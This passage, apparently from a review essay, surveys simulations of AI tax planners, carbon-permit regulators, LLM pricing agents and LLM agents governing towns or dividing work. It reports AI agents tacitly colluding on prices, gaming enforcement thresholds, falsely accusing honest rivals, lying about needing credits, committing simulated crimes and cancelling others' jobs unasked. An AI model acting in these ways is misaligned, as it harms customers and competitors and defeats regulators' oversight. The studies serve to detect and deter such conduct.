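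*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds prices, savings, interest rates and unemployment. Fifty households, played by a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, decide how much to work and spend over 120 months, and review their past decisions every quarter. Another language model sets the taxes. Its taxes did no better than the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity (measured here as average household wealth) for the first 40 months, but did better from then on. Equality settled between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 under the US schedule.

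The drawback was inflation of about 8% a year, higher than under the Saez schedule. Wang and colleagues call that rate healthy, but many central banks aim for about 2%. The objective did not include inflation, so the planner was not directly rewarded for limiting it. Unemployment was between 2% and 5% under all three tax systems and above 10% without taxes.

### How far to trust the results

The simulations give conflicting results on whether taxes reduce output. In *The AI Economist*, output is always highest without taxes, because taxes discourage work, while in *TaxAgent* the economy without taxes is the least productive. Each result follows from how the researchers modelled work, spending and prices, so a government that relied on one of these models would also be relying on its assumptions.

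*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the evidence from *The AI Economist* "suggestive rather than decisive". The planner's lead depends on the welfare formula and on the simulation leaving out some responses to taxes, such as emigrating or hiding income. There is also no proof that the training reaches the best schedule. It ends when the schedule stops changing, and the result can depend on technical settings. Zheng and colleagues found that runs from different random starts produced similar schedules, which is reassuring, but those runs all used the same staged training.

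Larger simulations do not remove these problems. Rawat describes one with 1,000 households in which output per person under the learned policy was four times as high as under the Saez formula and 19 times as high as under 2022 US tax rates. No real tax reform has come close to a 19-fold gain, which suggests that the simulated economy responds to taxes very differently from a real one. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as policy. For now, such planners are more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed tax, such as opportunities for gaming, than for setting its rates.

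### When taxpayers have AI agents

The simulated workers try many ways of earning and keep those that pay best. Few people respond to taxes this thoroughly, but AI agents could help ordinary taxpayers do the same. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that tax professionals increasingly use generative AI, though concerns remain about its accuracy and transparency.

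If agents help people respond more strongly to taxes, the elasticity rises and the Saez formula gives lower rates. But much of that response might not change how much anyone works. An agent could, for example, change a tax bill by moving a bonus from December to January. A government should first try to remove the opportunity to shift income this way. If it taxed average income over two years, the worker who earned nothing and then 200 coins would pay 100 coins in total, the same as the worker with a steady income.

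Gaming would also benefit some taxpayers more than others. A business owner can often choose when to receive income, while a salaried employee usually cannot, however good their agent is. If the government made up the lost revenue by raising everyone's rates, employees would pay more tax to cover the owners' savings.

Taxpayers could also manipulate a planner that learns from their behaviour. Suppose ten million people use the same tax agent, and it advises all of them to postpone 5% of their income whenever the top rate rises. Reported income would fall, and the planner would lower the rate again as if high taxes had discouraged work. The customers would not have to conspire, because they would all be following the same advice. Rawat cites a warning from a review by Tacchetti and colleagues that models of human behaviour learned from past data are unreliable when people know they are being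 modelled. A tax authority would need data that taxpayers cannot easily influence, such as hours worked or goods produced.

Changing the rules less often might help. In *LLM Economist*, the planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it revised taxes every eight steps, but 90% when it waited 128 steps for workers to adjust. Fast agents might adjust sooner, which would allow shorter tax years. But agents that tried to predict and influence the planner's next move might never settle into stable behavior.

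Agents could also do the work that earns the income. Tax would then discourage human effort less, but it might discourage people from paying for computing. Suppose an agent earns 50 coins using 30 coins' worth of computing. A 50% tax on revenue leaves the owner with 25 coins, less than the computing cost, so the owner switches the agent off. A 50% tax on the profit of 20 coins leaves a gain of 10, so the owner keeps it running. To tax profit, however, the tax office would have to check the computing bill, which the owner has a reason to exaggerate.

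None of these simulations lets a taxpayer's agent file a false return. A real agent might claim an expense that never existed, either by mistake or because its developer rewarded it for large refunds. The taxpayer may approve the return without understanding it, just as an official may approve an AI's tax bill. Holding taxpayers responsible gives them a reason to choose a careful agent, but they may be unable to tell which ones are careful. If the same false claim appears in thousands of returns, the company that supplies the agent can find and correct the fault more easily than the taxpayers can, which is a strong reason to make it share the liability.

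## Simulations in which an AI prices carbon or penalises firms

Carbon prices and fines are meant to discourage certain behaviour, whereas income taxes discourage work only as a side effect. Simulations of carbon prices and fines therefore have to show that firms change what they do instead of simply paying. Researchers have tested both on simulated firms that adapt to the rules.

### Dividing carbon permits

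Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and penalises firms that emit more than their permits cover. Firms can trade permits, but someone must first decide how many each firm receives. *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave this decision to a regulator trained by reinforcement learning.

Five firms move around a grid adapted from *The AI Economist*. They produce goods, trade permits, invest in cleaner production and build green energy projects. Over ten simulated years, the regulator decides how many permits to release and how to share them out. Its objective is:

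welfare = total coins × equality × e^(−c × excess emissions)

Excess emissions are those above a firm's permits, and c sets how much they count. The learned regulator scored higher than fixed rules such as allocating permits by firm size. Under the learned regulator, firms built more green projects and exceeded their permits by less, but they also produced more, and total emissions were higher.

The formula allows this because it counts only emissions above a firm's permits. Suppose there are 120 permits and no trading. One firm receives 100 permits and emits 40 tonnes, while another receives 20 and emits 60. Total emissions are 100 tonnes, of which 40 are excess. If the regulator instead gives the firms 50 and 70 permits and each uses all of them, the excess falls to zero while total emissions rise to 120 tonnes. A defender could reply that the cap is the climate target, so emissions within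 it are acceptable. In that case, the size of the cap matters more for the climate than how the permits are divided.

The regulator also sees each firm's size and research ability, which real firms might misreport. Wang and colleagues chose the simulation's settings without real market data, and they do not endorse using learned policies for actual policymaking.

### Learning a Pigovian tax

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to find a Pigovian tax without telling it how much harm each action does. In one of their games, agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water supply, but cleaning earns nothing, so self-interested agents prefer to pick while someone else cleans.

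The planner sees the whole game and every action. It gives each agent a tax rate, θ, and a share of the revenue, δ, so that an agent who earns r ends up with:

r × (1 − θ) + δ × total revenue

If two pickers earn 10 points each and pay 40% in tax, they keep 6 each, and the planner can pay the remaining 8 to a cleaner. The planner's reward is the sum of everyone's points, and cleaning leads to more apples, so the planner learns to pay for cleaning. In a game with five agents, two became full-time pickers and paid heavy taxes, one became a full-time cleaner and received a large subsidy, and the other two did both.

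This is a small version of Parson's Pigovian Max, and it works partly because the harm in the game appears quickly and is measured in apples, the same unit that the planner counts. Carbon dioxide does its damage over decades, and some of that damage is as hard to price as Mises's waterfall. A planner setting a real carbon tax would have to learn from a model of the climate and the economy, and any error in the model's estimate of damage would carry over into the tax.

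### How complicated should a carbon tax be?

Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025) used such a model in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*. The model has twelve generations alive at once, uncertain climate damage and a possible tipping point beyond which damage grows abruptly. Neural networks estimate how households and firms respond to many possible taxes, and a second statistical model then searches for the best tax. Without a tax, the simulated world warms by about 3°C over 150 years.

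The simplest rule has two coefficients:

tax rate = a + b × cumulative emissions

Kübler and colleagues looked for the best version of the carbon tax that leaves no generation worse off, using the revenue to compensate people who would otherwise lose. It raised welfare by as much as a 0.42% increase in everyone's consumption would. Letting the tax also depend on the carbon intensity of production and on how close the climate is to the tipping point increased the gain only to 0.45%.

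This result weakens the case for letting an opaque system set the tax. A parliament can debate two coefficients, and a company planning a factory can use them to forecast its tax. With the published values, the rate starts below 1% and reaches about 17% if cumulative emissions nearly double. As with Rosa's benefit schedule, AI can help find the rule and an ordinary program can apply it. An opaque system would have to offer a much larger gain than 0.03 percentage points to justify giving up a rule that people can understand.

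The study does not rule out a gain from greater complexity, because even its more complex rule only adds up three quantities with fixed weights. Kübler and colleagues suggest testing nonlinear rules next. The permit simulation also seems to favour complexity, since the learned regulator beat simple rules by treating firms differently. But dividing permits well requires information about each firm, whereas a uniform tax such as the carbon levy lets firms use their own knowledge to decide where to cut emissions.

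A political choice affected the results far more than the extra complexity did. When Kübler and colleagues dropped the condition that no generation may lose, and fixed in advance how to share the revenue, the gain rose to 1.6%. The tax started at about 35%, warming fell to about 2.7°C, and people born near 2100 gained almost 5%, but some of the generations alive at the start lost up to 5%.

### Pricing agents that collude

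A firm pays a carbon tax for the harm it causes, even if it has done nothing wrong, but it can be sanctioned only for an offence. In most of the relevant simulations, that offence is collusion, in which firms keep prices high or divide up a market instead of competing.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues let two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could not communicate, but prices still settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. They stayed high partly because the agents avoided price wars. When the researchers inserted a concern about price wars into an agent's notes, it charged more.

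Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker version of the effect with a cheaper model and then tested three remedies. A written warning reduced prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting a firm's expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered them further. The damages were based on a theory by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it because each price rise increases the expected penalty.

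### A public table of offences and penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a fuller system of penalties. Two firms run by language models decide how much to produce of two products. In a typical set-up, each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The firms can collude without communicating if each specialises in one product and leaves the other to its rival.

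The demand figures from the replicated study show why it is tempting for the firms to collude by dividing the market. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more than when they compete.

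To deter it, the penalties must satisfy:

chance of a penalty × loss from the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

Before each run, the system publishes a table of offences, penalties and ways to regain good standing. A firm first receives a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the system suspends it from the market for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of good conduct earn a credit that can reduce a fine. In the example, the lowest fine would be $630, so it would deter collusion if the firm had at least a 57% chance of receiving it.

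One program checks the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as simultaneous changes, high concentration or specialisation. Another applies the penalties and records every step in a permanent log. Both follow fixed rules and can impose only the penalties in the table. The experiment therefore tests automated punishment of AI agents, but not by an AI that uses its own judgement.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with a market without rules and with one where the firms' instructions prohibited collusion but nobody enforced the ban. They ran each version 90 times, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI both alone and in mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 for no evidence to 4 for severe:

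| | No rules | Written ban | Automated penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average combined profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The penalties reduced mean severity for all three models and all three mixed pairs. The written ban was unreliable. It reduced the score of xAI's Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

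The fines may not explain all of the improvement. Firms under the penalty system also received notices every round that gave their current status, warned them about what would happen next and advised them to diversify. Firms under the written ban received one general text, repeated each round. A version of the simulation with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

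The scoring also favours the penalty system, because the severity score measures concentration and specialisation, the same two things the program looks for. A firm that learned to stay just below the program's thresholds would receive a better score. One condition for relief from a penalty, for instance, allows a firm to hold 77% of a product's sales, whereas the larger share under competition would be about 64%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds. The prices customers pay would be a more independent test. Profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves accounted for part of that.

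The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the suspected collusion had not lasted long enough. The threat of punishment alone was evidently not enough, and a real authority that intervened this often would need a quick way to handle disputes.

Real competitors may use different AI systems, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion would survive those differences. It survived in *Institutional AI*, where mixed pairs without rules scored between 2.93 and 3.60 for collusion and identical pairs scored between 2.80 and 3.20. A regulator should not assume that competition between AI suppliers will prevent collusion.

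### Different models, different remedies

Other forms of supervision work less consistently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez (2026) tested three on pricing agents: recording their decisions, making them revise a price once, and vetoing prices. A veto brought the price set by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level. For DeepSeek-Chat V3, a forced revision worked better and pushed the price below that level. The price set by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive level under all three.

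The agents' notes suggest why. DeepSeek's model treated the regulator's limit as a target to overshoot, while GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it. Claude described the lower price in its notes as something it had discovered about the market. A remedy that works in a regulator's tests might therefore stop working after a firm changes its model. The agents' explanations would give the regulator little warning of this, because neither their private notes nor their public justifications reliably revealed how they understood the rule. A structured yes-or-no disclosure flag was the clearest of the three channels, but it was not reliable enough on its own.

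In *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), language models share a stock of fish, and one greedy outsider is enough to destroy it within two or three rounds. Social pressure generally fails to prevent this. When a majority vote immediately returns the outsider's catch to the shared stock, results improve by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return is less effective.

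The remedy suits fishing because returning the catch repairs the damage. An authority could also refund customers who paid too much, if it could identify them and calculate the overcharge. Confiscating a firm's profit would not remove the carbon dioxide it had emitted, though the authority could make the firm pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. Majority voting is also risky when the voters are competitors, because they may gain from punishing an honest rival.

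### What a high price proves

A penalty for collusion also requires evidence that firms are colluding. Tran and Yu (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026) argue that high prices are not enough evidence, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. To test for this punishment, they copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compare its rival's response with what happens in the original.

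This test showed what reinforcement learning teaches small language models about punishment. Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rivals. Those that trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but not to respond when someone else cut theirs. Agents that trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. None learned to start the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting, because they hardly ever tried one.

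Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Agents that had learned to avoid retaliation and agents that had learned to match price cuts both charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A 10% price cut was profitable against the agents that had learned to avoid retaliation, because they did not react. Against the agents that had learned to match cuts, it lost money in four of nine training runs, because the rival matched it. Only those four pairs enforced their high prices, and they still did not deter small cuts.

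A program that looks only at prices or market shares would penalise both the agents that retaliate when undercut and those that never respond. That might be acceptable for a charge on overpricing, since customers pay the same either way. It is harder to defend if the penalty is for running a cartel. The right remedy may also differ, because a new competitor could easily undercut the agents that never respond but would face retaliation from the others.

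Regulators can run this test on AI agents but not on human managers, who can't be copied and put through the same week twice. The test requires access to the firm's software and a realistic simulation of its market. Reading the agents' reasoning is not a substitute, because most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

### False accusations, appeals and tampering

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) examined false accusations in simulations of online marketing, competing chatbots and fishing. Half of the agents were badly behaved, and any report of a violation removed the accused agent. Some of the bad agents had been trained only on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, yet they began to falsely report honest competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

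A better system rated each agent's reliability and lowered the rating more sharply after repeated false reports. It removed good agents half as often while catching the same share of bad ones. This would help against competitors who lie often, but a firm with a good record could still make one well-timed false accusation. *Institutional AI* avoids the problem by not relying on reports, but it does not measure how often its program penalises innocent firms.

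The simulation also does not include appeals. A guilty firm can return to good standing by changing its behaviour, but an innocent firm needs a way to show that the program made a mistake and to recover its money. Researchers could test an appeals process by adding known errors to the program's data and measuring how many wrongful fines it reverses, and how quickly. They would also have to check whether guilty firms used appeals to delay their penalties.

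Lobbying is missing because the firms cannot change the table of penalties. In the example above, dividing the market for 50 rounds would bring each firm almost $18,000 more than competing. If lobbying were possible, each firm would have reason to spend part of that gain persuading the authority to raise its thresholds, the kind of quiet capture that Parson feared.

The simulated regulators also receive accurate data, unlike the agents in the carbon levy with the faulty meter. A more realistic simulation would let firms pay to falsify their readings and let the regulator pay for independent checks. It could show whether heavier penalties reduce emissions or just give firms more reason to tamper.

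## Tests of language models that distribute resources and govern groups

The tax planner in *The AI Economist* was trained for a billion steps in one simulated economy. A government that delegates decisions today is more likely to buy a general-purpose language model, which has had no such training. Researchers have tested how these models behave when they hand out work, make laws for a simulated town or divide a job among several agents.

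### One model hands out the work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it was the mayor of a small town with a long list of jobs to assign. The 12 workers were smaller language models of very different ability, and the jobs were maths problems and factual questions that take several steps to answer. A worker earned a commission whether or not it answered correctly, so the number of jobs it received represented its income. If it failed, the mayor could give the job to another worker. Each model played mayor in 63 runs, each with 50 jobs and about 100 decisions.

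After every decision, the mayor saw each worker's record and the Gini coefficient of the jobs handed out so far. The best workers gave more correct answers for the computing they used, so relying on them raised output but left the others with little. Shi and colleagues scored the result as:

score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × return on investment

Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of computing. Assigning every job at random gave an equality (1 − the Gini coefficient) of 0.817 and a return of 33.80. Their product, about 27.6, is close to the reported score of 27.63. Other rows match less closely, probably because each figure is an average over many runs.

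| Who assigned the jobs | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that picks the worker with the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| A rule that picks from the workers with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best of 20 models | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

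A rule that picked the worker with the fewest jobs, breaking ties by return, beat all 20 models. Random choice beat 15 of them.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour output over equality. All 20 models distributed work less equally than random choice did, and got a higher return. But they gained little from the inequality. The rule based on output alone reached a return of 122, while no model got much above 70.

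The comparison is a little unfair because the instructions asked the mayor to be fair and efficient but didn't give the formula. A model told to maximise the score might have done better. The formula is also a choice, as it was for the tax planner, and a town that cared only about output would prefer the second rule in the table. Still, a ministry that has settled on a formula has little reason to let a language model make each decision if one line of code does better.

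Conversational skill was a poor predictor of these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first on Arena, a popular chatbot ranking, but came 19th and 13th here. DeepSeek-V3 was 25th on Arena and first here. Part of the reason may be that some models assigned jobs by reputation. At the start, the mayor saw every worker's scores on standard tests. The number of jobs Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with those scores but only 0.26 with the worker's actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. A benefits system that worked like Grok 4 would keep treating families according to old records after their circumstances had changed.

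Shi and colleagues found that small changes to the instructions, tested on ten of the models, also shifted who got the work. Threatening a penalty for high inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by about 6. Promising a reward had much the same effect, while appealing to social norms or to the value of fairness had less than half that effect. The threat had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, where equality rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and the return fell from 72 to 53. With DeepSeek-V3.1, equality fell slightly under both the threat and the reward.

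By contrast, limiting the mayor to one-sentence explanations lowered DeepSeek-V3's equality from 0.59 to 0.45. An office that shortened the model's replies to save money could therefore redistribute work without anyone deciding to.

An agency wants a system that follows its instructions, so the models' response to them is not alarming in itself. It would be dangerous if a model also responded to threats from the people whose claims it decides. Shi and colleagues did not test this. They put every threat in the operator's instructions and used it to push for more equality. Their 2026 version, published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reports the same main findings.

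### Ten agents and a town hall

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) let agents govern simulated towns without a mayor. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents. Each town had ten agents and ran for up to 15 days. Agents started with three credits each, constantly lost energy, needed credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also pay, rob or punch one another and set fire to buildings, though the rules prohibited theft, violence and arson.

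Any agent could propose a law. If 70% of the agents voted for it, an administrator program put it into effect. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Laws and other proposals | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 12 |
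| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 15 |

The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website, and the numbers of proposals come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. The crime counts are uncertain because Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of crimes in the mixed town adds up to only 237.

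On its first day, the Claude town passed an "inaction tax" that took credits from agents judged to be stagnating. The agent that proposed it had been instructed to push for taxes and redistribution, and to build an economy that punished inaction. The constitution that the researchers supplied also described stagnation as a breach of the social contract. The tax is therefore better evidence of the instructions than of any political leaning in the model. Everyone started with the same number of credits, but by the end their distribution had a Gini coefficient of 0.48.

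The agents in this town cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour, despite an instruction not to vote for everything. Such a vote provides little oversight. If copies of one model share a blind spot, they may approve a bad proposal for the same reason that one of them wrote it.

The crime count also leaves out lying. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for deception, then checked the cases it flagged against the record of every agent's credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits told another that it had none and would shut down, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. A plea sent to five agents counted as five cases, so the 18 came from only a few episodes.

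For a benefits system, these false claims of need matter more than the arson. The researchers could detect them because the credit record did not depend on what the agents said, much as regulators can use an independent sensor to catch a firm that underreports its emissions.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown. The two Claude agents committed three, all by an agent called Kade, which threatened and twice robbed a neighbour that had repeatedly burned down Kade's home. These three acts of retaliation, among more than 8,000 actions, are weak evidence for Emergence AI's conclusion that safe agents can learn unsafe behaviour from others. Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Their jobs may partly explain this drop, because the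 three Grok agents in the mixed town filled only three of the ten roles.

The experiment is a poor ranking of AI companies for several reasons. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found similar overall outcomes, but they report figures from only one run of each. To save money, they mostly used small, fast models, and the Grok version did not reason step by step before acting. The instructions also encouraged conflict. The researchers told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture it, and told every agent that it could gain influence by punching or intimidating others, while warning that violence was a crime.

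The company recommends safety controls that engineers can verify mathematically, and Gizmodo points out that it also sells them. The idea is still sound. Akkil and colleagues distinguish between telling an agent not to do something and building software that prevents it. A ministry could tell its agents not to cut a family's benefit by more than 20% without an official's approval, or it could have the payment system block such cuts. The block would work even if the agents ignored their instructions, but it would not stop them from lying about why they wanted the cut.

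### When nobody owns the result

The agents in these towns competed for credits, but problems can also arise in a team whose members share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found such problems when they gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

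The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more. A benefits office makes a similar choice when it decides how many eligible families it is willing to miss in order to save money.

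A manager divided the team's work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program had a catch rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

Some finance ministers might accept more missed cases for a lower bill, but nobody on the team had decided to change the balance between lives and money. It changed because someone had divided up the work.

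Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents responsible for one part of the program were less likely to run the whole program on patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed people. Those that did discover this were also less likely to fix it, and some explained the harm away or treated it as another agent's job.

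The statistics support this explanation. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 percentage points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The runs in which agents tested more may have differed in other ways, so this is not proof. The researchers also used a language model to label the agents' behaviour, and it had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

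More checking by colleagues did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. Together they raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15.

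The carbon levy with the faulty meter has the same weakness, because no agent in the chain is assigned to check whether the plant owes the money. A lead agent that could suspend a bill and check it against outside records might catch the error, though a person or public body would still have to be accountable for it.

### One agent for everyone or one for each

Households and firms that deal with an automated tax or benefits office may soon have their own agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone who shares a scarce resource with a group of agents that each acted for one person and could message one another.

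The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible result when researchers divided a computing budget, compared with 30% for separate agents. It also did better in a queue for software changes (92% against 81%) and at finding urgent appointments in a fully booked clinic (84% against 71%). In group meal orders and travel bookings, the shared agent honoured an individual's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

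Of these tests, the computing budget is most like a public budget. Groups of 4 to 16 researchers wanted more computing than was available, and their agents had to work out whose jobs should wait. Many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

Agents running on models from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking between four and seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. The runs with this interference usually produced more value overall. A planner scored only on total value would therefore learn to accept it, even though a researcher whose job was cancelled would have a legitimate complaint.

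These results probably make central control look better than it would be in practice. The shared agent had more information than the separate agents, and none of it was false, because the simulated researchers described their deadlines honestly. The scoring also took those descriptions as the true value of each job. Real applicants who know that one agent will rank their requests have a reason to exaggerate, much as the foundry manager had a reason to understate capacity.

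Separate agents could also do much better with the right help, which differed by setting. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent. When it had instructions to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the shared agent, but the largest groups did not. In the clinic, the separate agents often had the facts they needed but offered urgent patients a later date or another alternative. Clearer booking instructions raised their success rate with Opus 5 from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent.

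A lead did not help with group bookings. When the researchers repeated runs that had failed, 47% succeeded with a lead and 46% without one. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the special request, but received it in time in only about half to two-thirds of runs. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. A tax office could similarly prevent its billing agent from issuing a penalty while an objection from the firm is unread.

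### Which results will outlast the models

The rankings of individual models will become outdated fastest. A newer model could probably follow the equal-shares rule if given the scoring formula, and might remember to recharge in a simulated town. But more capable models do not necessarily judge fairness more like people do. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to imagine being pirates dividing treasure and judge their own share, then compared the answers with those of 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the main comparison, gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model.

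The models generally applied stricter standards of fairness than people did. They also almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off but helped someone else, though people sometimes did. Agreement with people matters if a ministry expects a model to stand in for public opinion, but it does not prove good judgement, since the people often disagreed with one another.

The effects of dividing work among agents are likely to last longer, because Srinivasan, Paliskara and their colleagues changed only the arrangement and kept the model the same. Even a very capable agent can miss a fault in the whole task if it sees only one part. Greater capability did not reliably close the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, about 3 points, on the news recommender. A ministry that replaces its model would therefore have to test the whole team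 again, because it could not predict the team's behavior from a good result with one agent or on one task.

Using many copies of the same model creates another structural problem, because the copies can all react alike to the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared forecast about other drivers led agents to keep avoiding the quicker road. People responded in more varied ways, and 129 of the 240 participants averaged less than 60 minutes, which no agent did. The study attributes this to the similarity of the agents' reactions, though it does not isolate the effect of people's variety.

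One remedy is to give each copy of a model different information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs without extra information, 5.1 when every agent received the same number, and 7.3 when each agent received a different number. The numbers had no effect on a model called Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

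If most households used the same AI assistant, a benefits office's notice that Monday will be busy might lead them all to come on Tuesday instead. The office could avoid the crowd by giving each household its own appointment, whichever model the assistants used.

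## Experiments with people: consent and supervision

Researchers have used surveys and games with real payouts to ask people whether they would accept an AI's decisions about their money. Simulated taxpayers cannot show this. Zheng and colleagues had people play under tax rates that an AI had learned, but did not ask whether they wanted those rates. Other experiments test whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong, which matters because many plans for delegation rely on human reviewers.

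### An AI that learns to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, trained an AI to design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. Their game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. The players privately decide how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. Players earn more money the more coins they end up with.

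Koster and colleagues began with three rules based on familiar ideas of fairness. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same. The libertarian rule gives each player back their own contribution plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at the share of their coins that players contributed, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 4 receives as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10. Suppose four players contribute 11 coins, which grow to 17.6:

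| Coins received | Coins contributed | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

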